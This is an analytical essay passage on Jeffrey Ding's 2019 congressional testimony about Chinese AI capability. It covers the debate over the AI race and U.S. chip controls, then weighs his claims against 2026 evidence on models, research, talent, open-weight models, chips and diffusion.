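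Roy Kamphausen asked Ding the toughest questions. He said he wanted Ding to reassure him, but wondered whether the argument about patent quality was "special pleading" on behalf of the West, and asked how Chinese scholars responded to it. Ding thanked him for the chance to argue against himself. He said Chinese analysts tended to play down their country's strengths, and that his figures on open-source software came from a Chinese government paper. He then gave the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission two reasons why he might be wrong.

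- **New kinds of chips.** A change in technology gives latecomers an opening. The industry had already moved from chips dominated by Intel to ARM's designs and then to Nvidia's graphics processors, and the next step, to chips customized for AI, might let new companies in. Ding added that American designers had built up advantages through long experience and investment.
- **Faster diffusion.** Perhaps people paid too much attention to invention and too little to diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use. The United States might remain the leading innovator while China put the innovations to work sooner.

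Ding remained optimistic because he expected Americans to prevent the accidents that destroy trust, to turn more research into commercial products, and to benefit from the clustering of companies and researchers. The first two were his own recommendations, so he was partly assuming that the government would take his advice, which is a weak reason for confidence about diffusion. His answer about Chinese scholars was better, though those scholars may have had the same motive as the state planners to stress weaknesses.

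Jeffrey Fiedler, who spoke last, countered the Sputnik example by saying that American officials had been bad at estimating Chinese capabilities and had been wrong about how quickly China could modernize its military. Kania had just made a similar point about her own field, where most people had once been deeply sceptical that China could innovate at all. Because past estimates had erred in both directions, the commissioners could not judge from history alone whether they were overrating or underrating China.

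Scepticism about AI hype also led to disagreement over human rights. Toner said people had somewhat overstated AI's role in the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and that the Chinese Communist Party would like foreigners to believe its technology was extremely sophisticated. Kania disagreed, saying that surveillance technology was central to the repression and that people feared it even where it was incomplete. When Fiedler pressed her, Toner said a ban on American investment in the companies involved should probably top the list of responses.

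### The press and the annual report

Reporters could easily fit Ding's testimony into the story he was trying to correct. Air Force Times' *Will China leapfrog the US in AI* (2019), published three days after the hearing, quoted his line that China "has been hyped as an AI superpower", but presented the hearing as an inquiry into how China's military could turn civilian technology into weapons. This matched the hearing's title and Cleveland's opening statement, but not Ding's testimony.

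The Commission sent its annual report to Congress in November 2019. According to TechNode (2019), which covers Chinese technology, the commissioners warned that Chinese companies and research institutes were developing uses of AI that "could undermine US economic leadership" and give China an asymmetrical advantage in warfare. They said China was prioritizing AI because it underpinned many other technologies and could rapidly change military capabilities. TechNode added some of the balance Ding had wanted, noting that China had plenty of data but inferior chipmaking and less talent than the United States.

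The commissioners' warning does not contradict Ding's testimony, because they wrote about what Chinese AI could do and he had described how far it had come. He had also told Talent that the military stakes were high. The commissioners evidently valued his expertise, because they called him back in February 2023. Ding lists that appearance in *Public Engagement*, along with one before the Senate Intelligence Committee that September.

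Other writers made similar arguments in 2019. Three months before the hearing, Nextgov's *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'* (2019) described how closely American and Chinese researchers worked together, sharing data and co-writing papers, but acknowledged that these ties carried security risks. In December, Pascal and Hwang (2019) argued that a mix of competition and cooperation would serve American interests better than an arms race. The race view had supporters in both parties, and Pascal and Hwang were responding to Andrew Yang, a Democratic presidential candidate who had said in a televised debate that the United States was potentially losing the AI arms race to China.

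### From the race view to chip controls

Schmidt and Work, whom the Foreign Affairs essay had named as believers in China's rise, became chair and vice-chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a separate body that Congress had created in 2018. In its interim report of November 2019, the commission said it was concerned that America's role as the leading innovator was under threat. In its final report, in March 2021, it warned that China could surpass the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change.

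The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence also addressed safety. Its *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) opens with a chapter on emerging threats and has others on the risks of autonomous weapons and on establishing "justified confidence" in AI systems. Schmidt, Work and their colleagues thought the United States could compete hard and be careful at the same time. Ding worried that, under pressure, it would put competition ahead of caution.

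Ding told the Commission that the need for supremacy over China should not drive policy. The clearest break with this advice came in October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser, had explained the thinking a month earlier, saying that the United States used to be content with staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now had to keep as large a lead as possible.

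Yet officials could have accepted Ding's whole assessment of Chinese AI and still chosen these controls. The controls were likely to work only if China depended on foreign chips, and Ding had listed that dependence among China's weaknesses. He saw Chinese weakness as a reason for patience, while the Biden administration saw it as an opportunity. Better information about China would not have settled this disagreement over how the United States should use its lead.

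Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American policymakers settled on chips as a chokepoint. It names Schmidt, CSET and the research organization RAND among those who appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. CSET had described Ding, Toner and Kania as its own people when it publicized their testimony. An institution with links to prominent critics of arms-race thinking may therefore have contributed to a policy that grew out of that thinking. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, wrote that leading AI laboratories and their investors had increasingly described AI development as a zero-sum game over the previous two years.

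Donald Trump adopted the race view even more openly when he returned to office in 2025. One of his first executive orders declared a need to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", as Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* recounts. In July his administration published an action plan about winning the race, which Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticizes for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge, starts from the premise that the idea of an AI race now shapes geopolitics. These writers oppose the race view and might exaggerate its influence, but the order and the plan support their account.

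People who agreed that there was a race still disagreed about exporting chips. According to Babic and Wong (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called export controls essential to winning the race, while Trump's critics, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, accused Trump of "selling out" national security. But David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had cited the need to win the same race as a reason to export advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

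## Which of his claims have held up by December 2026?

By December 2026 China had not overtaken the United States in AI. American companies still had the best models and most of the private investment and computing power. But their lead in models had shrunk to months, and China had caught up or moved ahead in some areas where Ding had seen lasting American strengths, including highly cited research and the free models that other developers build on. The evidence on diffusion, which became Ding's main subject after 2019, is mixed.

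### The lead in models

Ding's 2019 testimony barely mentioned large language models, but he addressed them in June 2023 in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a Foreign Affairs article written with Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao. They argued that Chinese language models lagged behind American ones and relied on foreign research and chips, so regulating AI in the United States would not hand China the lead.

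Three sets of scores show how the gap has changed since then. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* tracks ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, some of them secret. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines many tests into one index.

| Date | Source of scores | Best Chinese model tested | Best American model tested | Gap |
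|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Arena | DeepSeek-R1: 1,400 | o1: 1,405 | 5 |
| March 2026 | Arena | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview: 1,464 | Claude Opus 4.6: 1,503 | 39 |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 800 | GPT-5.5: 1,260 | 460 |
| July 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3: 57 | Claude Fable 5: about 60 | 3 |
| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis, harder version | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | 18 |

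DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1 in January 2025, and American technology shares temporarily lost more than a trillion dollars in value. On Arena, which scores models by users' votes, Stanford HAI puts R1's deficit at 0.4 percent (5 points) and the March 2026 gap at 2.7 percent (39 points). These percentages mean little because Arena scores, like chess ratings, have no natural zero. Under the chess formula, the American model would win about 51 percent of votes with a 5-point lead and about 56 percent with a 39-point lead. By that standard China had practically caught up, although votes show what people like, and companies may be able to tune their models to do well on Arena.

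China's models lagged further behind on harder tests. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, whereas the tests DeepSeek chose suggested about two. The model scored 97 percent on one set of competition mathematics problems, close to GPT-5.5's 100 percent. On a secret test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. GPT-5.5 led by 460 points overall, which means that its odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high. CAISI is part of the American government, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results.

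Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released in July 2026, came closer than V4 Pro. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third in the world. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat both top American models in a test of building web pages and other user interfaces. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that it had overturned the belief that China lagged by six to eight months. Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) reported that other analysts thought the gap could shrink to weeks.

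That was too generous. Artificial Analysis rated K3 about level with GPT-5.5, which CAISI had tested by 1 May, so K3 was at least two and a half months behind. K3's abilities were also uneven. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the leading American models at hacking.

By December American models had pulled away again, at least on Artificial Analysis's index, which had added more real software engineering, scientific research tasks and private questions in late October. Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked fourth on the old version and twelfth on the new one. 祁 (2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur, argues in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?") that the harder tests exposed a weakness in long tasks that a model does alone, which the old tests had missed. If so, China was never as close as it looked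 in July. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives a smaller gap of 11 or 12 points, but that is hard to reconcile with scores of 65 and 47, which are 18 points apart.

Epoch AI, a research group, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months. These estimates compare only released models. The leading American laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, and outsiders know even less about what Chinese companies hold back, so nobody can measure the true gap.

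Ding's central claim has held up. The American lead is much narrower than the leads he described in 2019, but it has lasted. One possible reason is that Chinese companies have learned partly by distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation helps a company stay close behind its rivals but is a poor way to overtake them. 祁 notes that American companies are now trying to stop this practice.

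### Papers and patents

China now leads in AI papers, total citations and patents granted, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*. Ding would have accepted most of that in 2019, because his claim was about the quality of the average paper or patent.

Ding is still right that Chinese AI papers are cited less on average than American ones. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* (2026) reports figures from the 2026 Index showing that China has 17.8 percent of the world's AI papers and 20.6 percent of citations, while the United States has 7.3 and 12.6 percent. Dividing share of citations by share of papers gives 1.16 for China and 1.73 for the United States, where 1 is the world average, so the average American paper gets about 50 percent more citations than the average Chinese one. The Next Web (2026) puts China's share of papers higher, at 23.2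 percent, which would make the American advantage larger.

But average citations matter less than they did. Ding put Chinese papers 15 percent below the world average, and they are now above it. China also has over 60 percent more citations in total than the United States, and it produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. China has therefore produced leading research in quantity, despite the low average that Ding reported.

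His claim about patents has held up better. China now accounts for 69.7 percent of the world's AI patents, but American patents still have more influence on later ones. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, notes that Chinese applicants file fewer than 10 percent of their applications abroad, so the old caveat that they file mostly in their home market still applies.

### Talent and money

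The United States still has by far the most AI researchers, but Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the number moving there has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, including an 80 percent fall in the last year. Arrivals were therefore still at 55 percent of their 2017 level a year earlier, then dropped to 11 percent. A drop this sudden may be due more to visa policy, or to how the Index tracks people, than to a gradual loss of appeal. Fewer arrivals will also take time to reduce the total number of researchers in the country.

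The shift began earlier among leading researchers. MacroPolo looked at the top fifth of AI researchers, judged by their papers at a major conference, and found that the share working in the United States fell from 59 percent in 2019 to 42 percent in 2022, while China's rose from 11 to 28 percent. The United States did lead in experts, but its lead depended on immigration and on Chinese graduates choosing to stay, so it was less structural than Ding suggested.

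Ding was right not to read too much into China's AI startup boom. Chinese startups took nearly half the money invested in AI startups worldwide in 2017, but investment later shifted toward the United States. According to the 2025 edition of the AI Index, private AI investment in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. These totals leave out government funds, which matter more in China, but closing a gap of nearly twelve to one would take a great deal of state money.

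### Open software and open models

Ding's strongest structural argument was about the foundation layer, where American developers led 66 percent of open-source AI software and Chinese developers led 13 percent. Chinese developers have since taken the lead in a newer kind of foundation, open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and adapt. In August 2024 the best open-weight model was Meta's Llama 3.1. By April 2026 the top three, according to Artificial Analysis, were all Chinese: Kimi K2.6, MiMo V2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In October, Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected Moonshot's new model to take first place once the company published its weights. Moonshot published them on 4 November.

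Ding's figure was about software for building models, so this does not refute it. The United States still looks stronger in that kind of software. PyTorch, which now belongs to an American non-profit foundation, is the standard tool, and DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories use it. A count of programs by country would also mean less now than in 2018, because the code-sharing site GitHub had 5.58 million AI projects in 2025 and most of them are surely minor.

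If a company gains from making the tools everyone uses, as Ding said, it should also gain from making a model that developers around the world adapt. By that reasoning, open-weight models are now a Chinese strength, and a large part of the foundation layer has passed from the United States to China. This advantage may be smaller than it sounds, because the best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

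### Cars and faces

Ding saw a sizeable American lead in self-driving cars. In 2025, Waymo reached about 450,000 rides a week across five American cities. Baidu's Apollo Go completed 11 million fully driverless rides in China that year, or about 210,000 a week, up 175 percent. The comparison favours Waymo because it uses a weekly rate Waymo reached during the year but Apollo Go's average for the whole year. Waymo was probably ahead, but a lead of around two to one over a fast-growing rival is not very secure. Ride counts also don't show which company has the better technology.

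Ding's judgement that China led in facial recognition still looks sound. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja and colleagues, 2023) found that China was substantially more likely than other countries to export surveillance AI. The lead counts for less in an overall comparison than it did in 2019, when facial recognition was one of the most visible uses of AI.

### Chips and plans

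Ding had told Roy Kamphausen that a shift to chips designed specifically for AI might give China an opening. The shift happened, but China did not overtake its competitors. Google and Amazon now train models on chips they designed, and Nvidia has adapted its processors to AI. Huawei also designs AI chips, but Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Ding had been thinking about who would design the new chips, but manufacturing them turned out to be the harder problem.

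*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it recorded, and China 15 percent. EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that limits on advanced computing could delay the next model from Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, into 2027 and stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or longer.

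Ding had raised chips as a possible opening for China, against his own case. That opening has not materialized, and the United States has kept its lead. But this is an imperfect test of his judgement, because he made no allowance for the export controls that began in 2022, and nobody knows how far Chinese companies would have got if they had been free to buy what they wanted. The controls also gave China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, and the results may take many years to appear.

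His prediction that some of China's plans would under-deliver was half right. The semiconductor fund he had criticized ran into a corruption scandal in 2022, when investigators detained several of its senior managers. The AI plan did better. Chinese officials put the output of the core AI industry at about 578 billion yuan in 2023, well above the 2025 target of 400 billion. This is weak evidence of success, because the boundary of the "core" industry is as fuzzy as Ding said. China's open-weight models are better evidence, because the plan called for world-leading results in some fields by 2025.

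### Diffusion

In 2019, Ding gave two reasons why he might be wrong, one of which was faster diffusion in China. By 2023, slow diffusion there had become his main reason for thinking that people overrated China.

He set out the case in *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power*, a journal article published that year. He argued that most assessments of a country's technology measure its ability to invent, using research budgets, patents and famous breakthroughs. But general-purpose technologies raise productivity only when ordinary firms across the economy adopt them, and a country can be good at inventing and bad at adopting. He cited the Soviet Union after the Second World War as a power that outsiders overrated for this reason, and the United States in the late nineteenth century as the opposite case, because it trailed Europe in science but was better at putting new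 machinery to work. Ding then sorted the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, an annual ranking of countries, into measures of invention and diffusion. China ranked about 14th on average for invention and about 47th for diffusion.

Ding testified to the Commission about China's workforce in February 2023 and took the argument to the Senate Intelligence Committee that September. He told the senators to look at how widely China had adopted cloud computing and industrial software, which he considered similar to AI, and said "those rates lag far behind the US", Delaney reported in *China's adoption of AI isn't as great as Washington fears*. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) extended the theory to earlier industrial revolutions and stressed the importance of training large numbers of ordinary engineers.

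The argument draws an analogy between adopting cloud computing and adopting AI. Slow cloud adoption is a reasonable warning sign, because a firm that keeps its records on paper will struggle to use AI for much. But countries sometimes skip a stage. Many Chinese consumers went from cash to paying by phone without ever using a credit card, and an AI model that anyone can reach from a phone may spread the same way.

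Other analysts now see adoption as China's strength. Li Cheng, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, and two co-authors compared the countries in June 2026 and found that China clearly led in AI applications and energy, while the United States dominated advanced chips and computing infrastructure. Chow (2026) reports that they credited cheap open models with speeding up AI adoption across the Chinese economy, and thought China could end American dominance within 10 to 20 years.

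Adoption figures do not settle the dispute. China's official internet survey counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or about 36 percent of the population. Microsoft estimated that about 28 percent of working-age people in the United States and about 16 percent in China used it in the second half of that year. Microsoft's estimates rely partly on data from its own products, which are less common in China, while the Chinese survey relies on people's answers. Neither source measures how much firms have changed the way they work, which is what Ding's theory is about.

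China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to CIW. This suggests that its factories can adopt new machinery very quickly, which is some evidence against the theory that China is generally weak at diffusion. But most factory robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI, and China has far more factories than the United States. Treating robot sales as evidence of AI adoption would be another case of the AI abstraction problem.

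The Chinese government seems to think it still has work to do in getting AI widely used. In August 2025 the State Council issued an "AI Plus" policy that aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach over 70 percent penetration by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030. Ding told the commissioners in 2019 that electricity had taken perhaps 40 years to have its full effect. ChatGPT, the first language model that large numbers of people used, appeared only in November 2022, so on that timescale it is too early to tell which country is better at putting AI to work.
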